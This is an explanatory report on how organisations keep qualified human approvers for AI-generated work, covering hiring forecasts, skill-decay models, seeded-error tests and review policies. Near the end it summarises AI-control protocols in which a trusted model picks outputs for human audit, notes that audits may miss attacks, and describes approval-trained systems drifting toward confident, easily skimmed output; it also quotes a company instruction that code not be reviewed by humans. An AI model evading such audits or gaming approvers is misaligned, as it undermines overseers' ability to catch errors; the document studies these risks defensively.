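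The objection is decisive against giving new juniors authority over AI work, but much weaker against letting them practise on it. A wrong verdict in a blind review harms nobody, and the junior learns what she didn't know from the comparison afterwards. Nobody seems to have compared juniors who start by reviewing with juniors who start by writing, so the best mix is unknown. An organisation could start a junior on blind reviews in her first month, alongside her unaided work, and still make her wait before she can approve anything.

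## Estimating how many qualified approvers there will be

Some juniors leave before they earn approval rights, and others stay but never earn them. An organisation that wants enough approvers in ten or fifteen years has to work out how many juniors to hire now.

### A firm with 100 approvers

Suppose a firm has 100 approvers, of whom 7% leave each year. It hires 20 juniors a year, and 35% of them qualify as approvers after eight years. Seven people leave and seven qualify (20 × 0.35), so the number of approvers stays at 100. These figures are hypothetical, but a firm can take its own from personnel records and use the same formula:

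approvers this year = 0.93 × approvers last year + 0.35 × juniors hired eight years ago

Now suppose AI takes over much of the juniors' work and the firm halves its hiring to ten a year. The number of approvers doesn't change for eight years, because the firm had already hired everyone who qualifies in that time. After that, only 3.5 people qualify each year on average, and the number of approvers falls towards 50, the level at which 3.5 would also leave each year.

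| Year | Hiring stays at 20 | Hiring halved | Hiring halved, then restored after year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 13 | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| 16 | 100 | 78 | 78 |
| 18 | 100 | 74 | 81 |
| 27 | 100 | 63 | 90 |

A firm that watches only its number of approvers sees no problem until year 9. Even if it restores hiring in year 8, the number keeps falling until year 16, and it is still only 90 in year 27. Keeping existing approvers works faster. If the firm cut departures from 7% to 5% starting in year 8, it would have 93 approvers in year 13 instead of 85.

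Averages like these are less useful for a small team. If each of the four seniors in the queue example has a 7% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 25% chance that at least one of them leaves. A large firm should also make a separate estimate for each critical system, because 100 approvers are little help if only one of them understands the payment code.

### Supply compared with need

The firm also has to forecast how many approvers it will need. The last column of this table shows how many juniors it would have to hire each year, starting now, to have enough approvers in year 13.

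| Change in need | Needed in year 13 | Available if hiring is halved | Juniors to hire each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% a year | 51 | 85 | 0 |
| Stays the same | 100 | 85 | 20 |
| Grows 3% a year | 147 | 85 | 51 |

If the firm halves hiring, it has 34 more approvers than it needs in the first case and 62 too few in the last. The hiring cut accounts for only 15 of those 62. If the firm kept hiring 20 juniors a year, it would have 100 approvers, which is still 47 too few. Halving hiring would produce about the right number if the need for approvers fell by 1.3% a year.

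The wide gap between 51 and 147 comes from fairly small differences in the assumptions. Suppose authors submit 10% more changes each year. The need for approvers falls by 5% a year if AI cuts an approver's time per change by about 14% a year, and grows by 3% if AI cuts it by about 6%. Nobody can forecast these time savings accurately for 13 years, so the firm should repeat the estimate every year with its latest review hours.

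### What payroll records show about junior hiring

The best-known evidence on junior employment comes from the records of ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees in those records and sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

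The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. This affects the estimate because today's hires will be the approvers in eight years.

Other records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. ProMarket describes Swedish employers who have replaced fewer departing juniors than usual. It also describes a US study of 62 million workers, in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment but left senior employment largely unchanged.

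For a rough sense of scale, suppose the firm with 100 approvers hired 19% fewer juniors. It would have 94 approvers in year 13 and eventually 81. The payroll figure isn't a forecast for any one firm, because it measures a gap in employment between occupations.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and report how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when they allow for other explanations.

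| Allowing for | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Of the three adjustments, the one for education changes the gap most, and with all three the gap is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the education adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of it began before ChatGPT.

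In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings to argue that it is premature to blame AI, because the occupations most exposed to it are also the easiest to do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work for the adjustment in the table, and most of the gap remained. But the two groups studied different data, and the dispute isn't settled.

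*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and that the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, says the role of language models "appears to be limited". *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a German study that found no significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after allowing for remote work and the recession, and an American study that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent graduates.

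AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring, since the fall is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But none of these studies measures the effect of senior sign-off rules, because none records which employers have them. An employer with such a rule might hire fewer juniors because their work gives seniors more to review, or hire more because it wants future approvers.

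The fall may also be temporary. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms whose workers suddenly become more productive. These firms freeze junior hiring at first but eventually return to their old ratio of juniors to seniors, sometimes after several swings. Even a short freeze would leave a firm with fewer approvers years later. If the firm with 100 approvers hired nobody for two years and then went back to hiring 20 juniors a year, it would drop to 86 approvers in year 10 and have only 93 in year 19.

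### Why a firm may prefer to poach

A firm that expects a shortage of approvers may still not train more juniors, for a reason the economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s. If a skill is useful to many employers, a trained worker can leave for whichever pays most, so the firm that trained her can't recover the cost. According to Becker, trainees therefore pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

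Juniors also help cover the cost of their training by doing routine work. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. The firm recovers its training costs while she is still learning, so it loses less if she then leaves. If AI can review the contracts, she has much less to offer in exchange for her training.

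Suppose a junior developer's pay and the seniors' teaching time cost $100,000 a year, and she does routine work worth the same amount. If AI can do that work for $30,000, the firm loses $70,000 a year by employing her. Over two years it loses $140,000, and because only 35% of juniors qualify, it spends $400,000 for each approver it gains. A rival that trains nobody could pay a new approver an extra $50,000 a year for eight years before spending as much. These numbers exclude anything extra the junior produces by using AI herself, which could reduce or eliminate the loss.

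Poaching works for one firm as long as the others keep training. If one of ten firms with 100 approvers each halves its junior hiring, it can stay at 100 by poaching 3.5 approvers a year from the other nine, a small loss for each. If all ten halve their junior hiring, they have about 850 approvers in total in year 13, and poaching only changes which firms are short. A poached approver also has to learn the new firm's systems.

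*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives a reason why some firms may train people anyway. In its model, AI outperforms the worker when it functions but sometimes fails, and two identical firms decide how much work to keep giving people. Pay is standardised, so the firms can't compete on wages, but workers prefer jobs that build skill. If this preference has only a weak effect on where they work, each firm invests less in skill than it would if nobody could leave, as Becker's argument suggests. If the effect is strong, firms may invest more to attract workers. One firm may also end up training people while the other recruits from the shared pool.

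In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn. If workers can leave, the firm may prefer to train those who are already nearly as good as the AI, because added skill is worth more to them and the offer of training therefore attracts them more. A reputation for good training could therefore help a firm recruit even if its beginners get little practice.

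AI can also make trainees more valuable. The economist Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that there is "a race between the two" effects, one reducing the profit from an apprentice and the other increasing it. In the model in *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), training is sure to remain at least as profitable as before AI if a fully trained person using AI is worth more than about 2.7 times what AI produces alone (the exact threshold is Euler's number, e). If an agent alone did work worth $50,000 a year, the trained engineer using it would have to be worth about $136,000. Below the threshold, training gets shorter because the employer has less knowledge to offer, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

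### Juniors who learn from weaker experts

A count of approvers does not measure how good they are. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models an economy in which every junior still has a job after automation, but expertise grows more slowly.

People in the model spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert combines her own skill with routine tasks, some done by machines and the rest by several novices. A novice who works with an expert acquires exactly that expert's skill. This skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which novices learn only by working alongside someone who has it. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so they work in exchange for training. Since wages can't fall below zero, more novices want to work with the best experts than those experts can take on.

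Expertise spreads because the best experts each train more than one successor. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of

(novices per expert)^θ

where θ is higher if exceptional experts are more common. With the paper's illustrative values of 1.7 novices per expert and θ = 0.5, output grows by 30% a period. If machines then take over more of the routine tasks and each expert needs only 1.2 novices, growth falls to just under 10%.

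Output still jumps by 68% at first under these values. Machines do the newly automated tasks better, and the novices whom top experts no longer need go to work for weaker experts who previously had none. But these novices learn less and later pass on less skill. Three periods after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation. Automation can leave society worse off overall if we give future generations enough weight, because novices can't pay the best experts to keep the training places that machines replace.

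The result reverses if AI saves the best experts enough time to run more projects and so take on more novices, or if new technology creates enough new work for novices. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go. The assumption that people learn from those they work beside has more support. Ide cites research at a Fortune 500 firm where younger engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues.

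No novice inherits an expert's skill exactly, so the growth rates aren't forecasts. The model still shows that a firm could keep 100 approvers but get worse approvals if its best engineers stopped working with juniors. Ide doesn't discuss senior sign-off rules, but such a rule might contribute to this, because approving other people's changes can use up the time that AI saves the best engineers.

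### Managers who choose too much AI

Besides reducing hiring, AI could lower the share of juniors who qualify. If that share fell from 35% to 17.5%, it would reduce the number of approvers as much as halving hiring would. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models how a worker's skill changes when someone decides how much she uses AI.

Her output in the model is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

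where S is her skill and u is how heavily she uses AI, from 0 to 1. The first part is her own work. In the second part, α is the help AI gives regardless of skill, β is the help that grows with her skill, and γ reduces the benefit as she uses AI more. Her skill moves gradually towards S̄(1 − u), where S̄ is her full potential. A worker who sets u at a quarter therefore ends up with three quarters of the skill she could have had.

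In this model, using AI can make sense even for someone who foresees the loss, because the extra output comes immediately and the skill fades later. The early gains can outweigh a permanent drop in output, an outcome Caosun and Aral call steady-state loss. It becomes an "augmentation trap" when the worker would have been better off if nobody had adopted AI. That can't happen if she chooses her own level of use based only on her output, but it can if a manager with a shorter time horizon chooses for her, or if her skill has a value to her that the employer ignores, such as helping her change jobs.

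In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The manager's choice leaves the worker's long-run skill 14% lower. A manager who expects to stay three years at the firm with 100 approvers has the same incentive to halve junior hiring, because the number of approvers doesn't fall until year 9, well after the manager has left.

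The most worrying result for juniors concerns AI that is useful even to people with little skill. Less skilled workers gain more from using such a tool, and the more they use it, the less they learn. In the paper's example, workers who start below a third of their potential eventually hand everything to AI and lose all their skill, while those who start above it use little or no AI and reach their full potential. This split is most likely in occupations where expertise takes a long time to build. A manager with a shorter horizon can cause a worker who would have recovered to lose her skill instead.

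These results depend on the assumption that skill falls in proportion to AI use. That is plausible for a junior who has an agent write everything, but less so for one who uses AI as a tutor, given the students who learned more with AI and the customer support agents who stayed more productive when their assistant went down. The model also covers only one worker, leaving out colleagues, teachers and approvers.

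### A model with dates attached

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with juniors and seniors. In this version, AI first covers tasks that rely on written-down knowledge, then covers more of the rest as its makers learn from everyone's use. The model assumes, based on productivity experiments, that AI eventually makes juniors 49% more productive on the tasks it covers and seniors 19% more productive on tasks that need tacit knowledge.

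The number of juniors falls until 2027 and then recovers, because juniors with AI can do tasks that used to require seniors, at about a third of the cost. Their share of staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. But in 2032 the number of seniors falls below what the firm needs, and the resulting loss of output reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050.

So in this model, hiring more juniors doesn't solve the problem, because people become seniors only by practising on tasks that AI doesn't cover, which become fewer every year. Catrinescu concludes that firms must deliberately give such work to juniors and make them answerable for it, as a sequence of approval rights does.

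The model's weakest assumption is the speed at which AI learns to reproduce experts' judgement. Catrinescu has no measurement of this speed and calls it the least identified parameter, but it affects both how many seniors the firm will need and how much practice is left for juniors. The model also takes the pace of AI adoption as given. It reproduces the direction of the payroll gap, but matching a single downward trend is weak evidence for dates that are years away, so 2032 is too uncertain for a firm to plan its hiring around.

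The model also assumes that using AI displaces the practice that creates expertise. One piece of evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study, which the Norwegian trial only partly supports. Another is the decline of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. New questions fell from over 200,000 a month in 2014 to about 1,400 in July 2026. This shows that programmers now ask elsewhere, but not that fewer of them become experts.

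### The case that firms will need fewer approvers

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that forecasts of AI-driven productivity wrongly assume new senior experts will keep arriving on schedule. This shortfall matters much less if firms need far fewer experts.

AI could make training faster, which would raise the long-run number of approvers because fewer juniors would drop out before qualifying. Faster training wouldn't otherwise change that number, which depends on how many juniors qualify each year and how many approvers leave. If the 65% who don't qualify drop out at a steady rate over eight years, about 52% would qualify after a five-year course. With hiring halved, the number of approvers would then settle at about 74 instead of 50. A firm would also discover and correct a hiring mistake three years sooner. Friebel and colleagues likewise find that when people learn faster, firms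 may permanently need fewer juniors for each senior.

AI could also let each approver handle more work. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models managers who can oversee more as AI takes over coordination. In the model, demand for managers falls but levels off above zero because part of the job always needs a person. An editor, for example, still has to decide whether to run a contested story.

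If a fifth of each review always needs a person, one approver can eventually handle at most five times as many changes. At that limit, the firm would need 20 approvers instead of 100 at today's volume, or 60 if the volume tripled. According to the paper, no one knows how large this part of the review is in real firms. Singh and colleagues report that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from half in late 2025, and that engineers still approve it. The number of approvers needed could fall much further if AI could check its own work well enough to replace a person, but an organisation would have to test this on its own systems.

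Junior jobs may also survive where the work is complex. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a long-term need for extra staff. They randomly assigned each manager a description of the work as either standardised or complex, meaning that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. When the work was complex, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and attached slightly more importance to human oversight, by 0.15 points.

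That is good news for juniors who get complex work. But the answers concern an imaginary vacancy, and the same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of juniors over the next two years, and of experienced people too, though by less. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced staff to oversee AI, but the managers' answers contradict this. A firm that counts on poaching might therefore face less competition for approvers than the earlier example suggests.

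If need falls by 5% a year, the firm with 100 approvers could stop hiring juniors and not run short until year 28. A warning about the pipeline would be wrong for that firm. But if it stopped hiring based on that forecast, found in year 8 that it still needed 100 approvers, and went back to hiring 20 juniors a year, it would have only 56 approvers by year 16, unless it could hire experienced approvers from other firms to fill the gap.

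A firm that trains too many approvers, by contrast, can cut its next intake within a year. It therefore makes sense to assume a constant need when hiring. Once the firm has recorded several years of falling review hours with no rise in escaped errors, it can reduce hiring gradually.

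## Testing whether approval catches errors and revising the rule

A firm that bases decisions on its escaped errors can count only the ones somebody has noticed, so it needs other measurements to estimate the rest. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so counting approvals or review hours isn't enough.

### Tracing escaped errors to their approval

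When a harmful error is discovered, someone other than the approver should find the change that caused it and work out why it got through, because the remedy depends on the reason. The approver of the payment retry may have had 15 other changes waiting, or may never have worked with this payment company. Or the change may have skipped approval, as reportedly happened at Amazon.

These errors are real, but the count is late and incomplete. In the earlier example, three harmful errors a week reach the shop's approvers, or 156 a year. If they catch 125 and miss 31, their detection rate is 80%. If only 15 of the missed errors surface that year, the rate appears to be 89%, so a firm that is slow to notice faults will overestimate its approvers' detection rate.

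Teams can also make the figure look better by blaming an incident on user error or by counting trivial refusals as harmful errors caught. Both are more likely if managers use the traces to punish people. Someone outside the team should classify the errors, using a definition written in advance.

### Planting known errors

When an organisation seeds errors in the work under review, it knows how many there are to find. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, rotated or retrained. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend seeded errors where natural ones are too rare to test people on. Neither paper tries the method in a live review queue.

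Suppose the shop plants 40 errors in a quarter and approvers catch 30. The detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The approvers may therefore be missing anywhere from one error in seven to two in five.

The shop also has to include changes it knows are sound, because an approver who refused everything would catch every seeded error. Gan and Gan combine the two results in a standard measure of sensitivity:

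d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound changes refused)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Approvers who catch 75% of errors and refuse 5% of sound changes have a d′ of 2.32. A team that catches 85% but refuses 20% of sound changes has a d′ of 1.88. This team catches more errors because it refuses changes more readily, but it is worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones.

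As with the juniors' case sets, the shop should keep a separate score for the errors its AI reviewer misses. Suppose the AI reviewer flags 28 of the 40 seeded errors, and the approvers catch 24 of those and 6 of the 12 it missed. The approvers' catch rate on the missed errors is 50%, but the confidence interval runs from 25% to 75%, so the shop needs many more seeded errors of the kinds its AI reviewer misses.

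Seeding can't measure how well approvers catch the kinds of errors nobody thought to plant. Approvers may also learn to recognise the seeded changes, for example because no customer asked for them, and managers who want a good result can plant errors that are easy to catch. A good source of errors to plant is the firm's own past errors that got through approval, rewritten to fit current code.

### Why one quarter settles little

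Suppose the approvers catch only 26 of 40 errors the next quarter, or 65%. A team that still catches 75% in the long run would catch 26 or fewer about one quarter in ten, so the drop may be due to chance.

A real decline is also easy to miss. If the true catch rate fell from 75% to 60%, comparing two quarters with 40 seeded errors each would show a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the shop would need about 150 seeded errors in each period, roughly a year's worth at 40 a quarter. Gan and Gan find that even a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can't detect the loss of skill in their model after one period without practice.

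The shop should therefore pool its results over the year. If the approver catches 30, 26, 31 and 28 errors in four quarters, the year's rate is 72%, with an interval of about 64% to 78%. The shop should decide beforehand which annual result would change the rule, so that nobody changes it because of one low quarter. The approver can still learn from a single miss the same day.

### How to seed safely

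A seeded error could reach customers, so the release software should hold a list of seeded changes and block them whatever the approver decides. She should be told that a change was seeded as soon as she records her decision, before anyone builds on it. Two people outside the review team can maintain the list and withdraw the seeded changes during an outage so that nobody wastes time on them.

Seeding also adds to the review load. Forty seeded changes a quarter is about three a week, which would raise the four seniors' weekly load from 60 changes to 63, against a capacity of 64. In the queue model, the mean time to approval would rise from 10 working hours to 40. To avoid this, the shop has to hold back other changes or add about an hour and a half of review time a week. The approvers would also see twice as many harmful errors as usual, which may make them more alert than normal.

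Approvers should know that seeding happens, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data for performance reviews. Goodhart's law also applies, so the measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Managers could see only the team's results, while each approver sees her own. Decisions about who may approve can be based on announced tests instead.

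Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for shorter reviews and fewer disagreements with the AI. Those records take almost no effort to collect, but like rising approval rates, they could mean either that the approver is tired or that the agent has improved. Review times can also mislead because an approver can leave a page open while she does something else.

### Repeat review and unaided tests

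In a repeat review, a second approver judges the same changes without knowing the first approver's verdicts. Suppose she reads 500 changes, including some that the first approver refused, and finds 20 harmful errors. If the first approver caught 16 of those 20, his detection rate is about 80%.

This method uses real errors and can uncover kinds that nobody thought to plant, but it leaves out any error that both approvers overlook. If the first approver caught 20 errors, missed five he could have caught, and missed ten that neither approver could see, his true rate would be 57% (20 ÷ 35). Reading 500 changes also takes 250 hours, nearly eight weeks of the four seniors' review time, so most firms can check only a small sample. A fresh approver who is friendly with the first can be lenient with him, so the firm should choose the changes at random and pick the second approver at random from those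 qualified.

Testing seniors and juniors on the same new cases, some with the AI reviewer's comments and some without, shows how well they catch errors unaided. If seniors still catch 85% of errors with the AI but their unaided rate has fallen from 75% to 60%, the decline won't show in their ordinary work. If juniors catch 84% with the AI and 40% without it, their assisted work is a poor guide to whether they are ready to approve.

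People concentrate harder in a test than in their daily work, so the result measures ability rather than everyday attention, which makes it useful alongside seeding. An approver who finds 85% of comparable errors in an unaided test but only 60% in the queue probably needs more time or fewer interruptions, and further training won't help much. Participants can cheat by sharing answers or secretly using AI, so the test needs fresh cases and some supervision.

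US nuclear reactor operators already take an operating test every year, according to Gan and Gan. To keep an active licence, they must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest that people who check AI work should likewise have regular tests, a minimum amount of practice, and supervised work if they fall short. The organisation would set the amount of practice based on the detection rate it wants.

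### Whether a better AI reviewer weakens the approvers

Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their model, evidence about an error adds up:

d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + AI checker

Skill fades without practice or training, both of which cost money. Each additional unit of evidence usually prevents fewer misses than the one before, so a better checker makes human skill worth less while the checker is working. An organisation that minimises its total costs will therefore maintain less of that skill. The table gives the results of the paper's numerical example.

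| AI checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in the last row foresees the loss and accepts it, so it isn't complacent. Retraining after the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. If skill fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to help, the organisation must start with 37% more skill than the minimum it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37).

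Gan and Gan propose that organisations state how many errors people must be able to catch without the checker, then maintain enough skill to catch that many until help arrives. In the example, guaranteeing that people can catch 50% of errors adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one.

The reasoning is sound given the assumptions, but the percentages come from illustrative values, such as a 15% loss of skill per period, where the period has no set length. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies do not settle whether experienced people lose much unaided skill at all. The best checker also leads to the fewest misses overall, 8.8% in the long run compared with 15.0% for the weakest. A firm that cares only about total misses should buy it and accept the weak reserve. A guaranteed minimum is worthwhile where errors during an interruption do unusual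 harm, or where an attacker could wait for an interruption.

An online shop can usually stop merging changes until its AI reviewer is back, and Gan and Gan accept that the reserve can be small or zero in that case. Approvers can also refuse more changes. In the example, refusing 20% of sound changes instead of 5% raises detection at the first failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

A more serious problem for the shop is an AI reviewer that keeps running but misses a new kind of fault. The model's reserve calculation begins only once someone recognises the failure, and that person may have to be the approver. The model also assumes that people and the AI reviewer provide independent evidence, which is wrong if both overlook late payment answers. So the shop also needs to test the AI reviewer regularly on new cases, as Gan and Gan recommend.

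### Whether overseeing AI degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more than people can follow, so people start approving by habit and then get less practice at the thinking they would need to step in.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired approvers accept whatever reads fluently, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder.

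Their remedies include asking approvers what assumption their approval rests on, planting errors, auditing past decisions and scheduling work without AI. They would also separate approvers from anyone who benefits when the work is approved, and remove output targets that discourage scrutiny.

The evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay or searching for growths in the bowel, whereas an approver often checks work that someone else produced with AI. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that agents take actions and are improving quickly. This is a good reason to expect that adapting will be difficult, but it doesn't show that people will fail to do so.

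A firm could test the claim by measuring people's unaided scores before and after two years of approving AI work, then comparing the changes with those of similar colleagues who approved little of it. Most of the remedies are worth trying whatever the result. A firm that tunes its agents on approvals should add traced errors and repeat reviews to the training signal, because an approval shows only that a reviewer accepted the change.

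### Work the approver can't judge

All these tests require somebody who knows the right answer. If the AI's work is beyond the approver's competence, she may approve it because she can't find an error, and her colleagues may be unable to plant a fair one to test her.

Experts can disagree widely about research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers judged each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed with researchers from the other pair 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Agreement was 68% among revised judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Both figures compare researchers who hadn't talked to each other, so partners persuading one another can't alone explain the rise.

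For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed. They estimate that researchers agree on such pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is hard to tell which models are better.

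TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. It still suggests that one senior's approval of a research plan is weak evidence that the plan is good. It would be better to have two seniors judge the plan separately, discuss it and record their confidence, and an AI reviewer can't yet replace them.

AI does much better on questions that a measured result can settle. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments they designed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power (a factor of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Anthropic similarly reports that AI agents found better ways to reduce measurable failures in AI models than experienced researchers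 had proposed.

An approver can therefore check work she couldn't have done herself if she has a trustworthy measure of the result. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to choose that measure. If she has no such measure and can't judge the work herself, she needs to be able to say "I can't assess this" without being penalized. The firm can then find an outside expert, limit where it uses the work, or withhold it.

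### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proof is the clearest way to check work that is too hard to follow. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program then checks every step. If the proof passes, nobody has to follow the argument to know that the statement is true, given its definitions and assumptions. Programmers can prove statements about software in the same way.

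People still have to check that the proven statement is the one they intended. Suppose an agent proves that the shop never records more than one payment for an order. The faulty retry satisfies this statement because, when the payment company's first answer is late, the shop records only the second payment. The customer still pays twice. The proof is correct, but the statement should have been about what the payment company charges.

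Even a proof that customers pay only once could rest on the false assumption that a charge didn't go through if no answer came back. An experienced approver would look for that mistake. When code comes with a proof, her job is to read the statement being proved, along with its definitions and assumptions. These may fill a page or two, while the code and proof fill thousands of lines. The shop can test her by planting a statement that is subtly wrong.

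In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of reviewers of ordinary code agreed that they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Few companies have a formal statement of what their whole checkout system should do, so proving code correct is most practical for small, critical parts, such as the code that prevents duplicate payments.

### Four ways to review AI work

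Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, which makes a free operating system, require human review of every pull request. The organisations require this for security and because a person needs to be responsible.

AWS, the Claude Code team and Duolingo instead sort work by risk, which saves people's attention for changes that could do the most damage.

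A third approach is to have AI review the work and people audit some of it. Meta does something similar for low-risk changes, because its reviewers can't keep up with the volume. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems try to cause harm, also favour audits. Gan and Gan describe protocols by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a weaker but trusted model chooses which outputs people examine. Gan and Gan object that these protocols assume an audit always reveals an attack, when whether it does depends on the auditors' skill.

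At the other extreme, Newman and colleagues write that OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Supporters of this approach see human deliberation as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised productivity.

The company with 500 changes a week can use the seeded test to compare the four. Suppose its AI reviewer catches 70% of harmful errors, the company fixes whatever the reviewer flags, and approvers catch half of the rest. As before, 25 changes a week are harmful, three of them on critical systems.

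| Approach | Changes people read a week | Senior hours | Critical errors released | Other errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People approve everything | 500 | 250 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| People approve critical changes | 60 | 30 | 0.45 | 6.6 |
| AI review, people audit 5% | 25 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| AI review only | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 6.6 |

Approving critical changes takes about 67 hours of senior time for each error stopped (30 ÷ 0.45). Extending approval to all other changes would take the same time per error, which may be justified to prevent a double charge but not a misaligned button. The company has four seniors, and the extension would require about 32.

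The audits happen after release, so they don't change the number of released errors in the table, but the company learns from them. Twenty-five audits a week would uncover about ten harmful errors a year, and more if the AI reviewer got worse. With no human review, the company would have to wait for customers to complain.

Some evidence suggests it is too early to remove people from most work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Software that has thorough tests and can be reversed quickly is a better candidate for removing people than most office work. For now, the shop's best choice is senior approval of critical changes, with AI review and random audits of the rest.

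### When to tighten, loosen or end the rule

The shop should write down its responses before it sees the results.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The year's detection rate is clearly below the minimum | Give approvers fewer changes and more time, then consider a second approver |
| Unaided scores fall while assisted scores hold | Schedule more unaided work and supervise anyone below the minimum |
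| Harmful errors escape through changes outside the rule | Add those systems to the critical list |
| Approvers find nothing harmful in 300 changes of one kind that the AI reviewer passed | Replace approval with audits for that kind |
| Approvers catch almost none of the errors the AI reviewer misses | End approval in its present form and find another safeguard |

Tightening the rule doesn't have to mean requiring more approvals, which would only make overloaded approvers miss more.

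The figure of 300 comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If approvers find no errors in n items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 1% for 300 items. If they notice only half of the errors, the rate could be 2%. A rate that high may be acceptable for help pages, but the shop would need a much longer clean record before it stopped approving payment changes.

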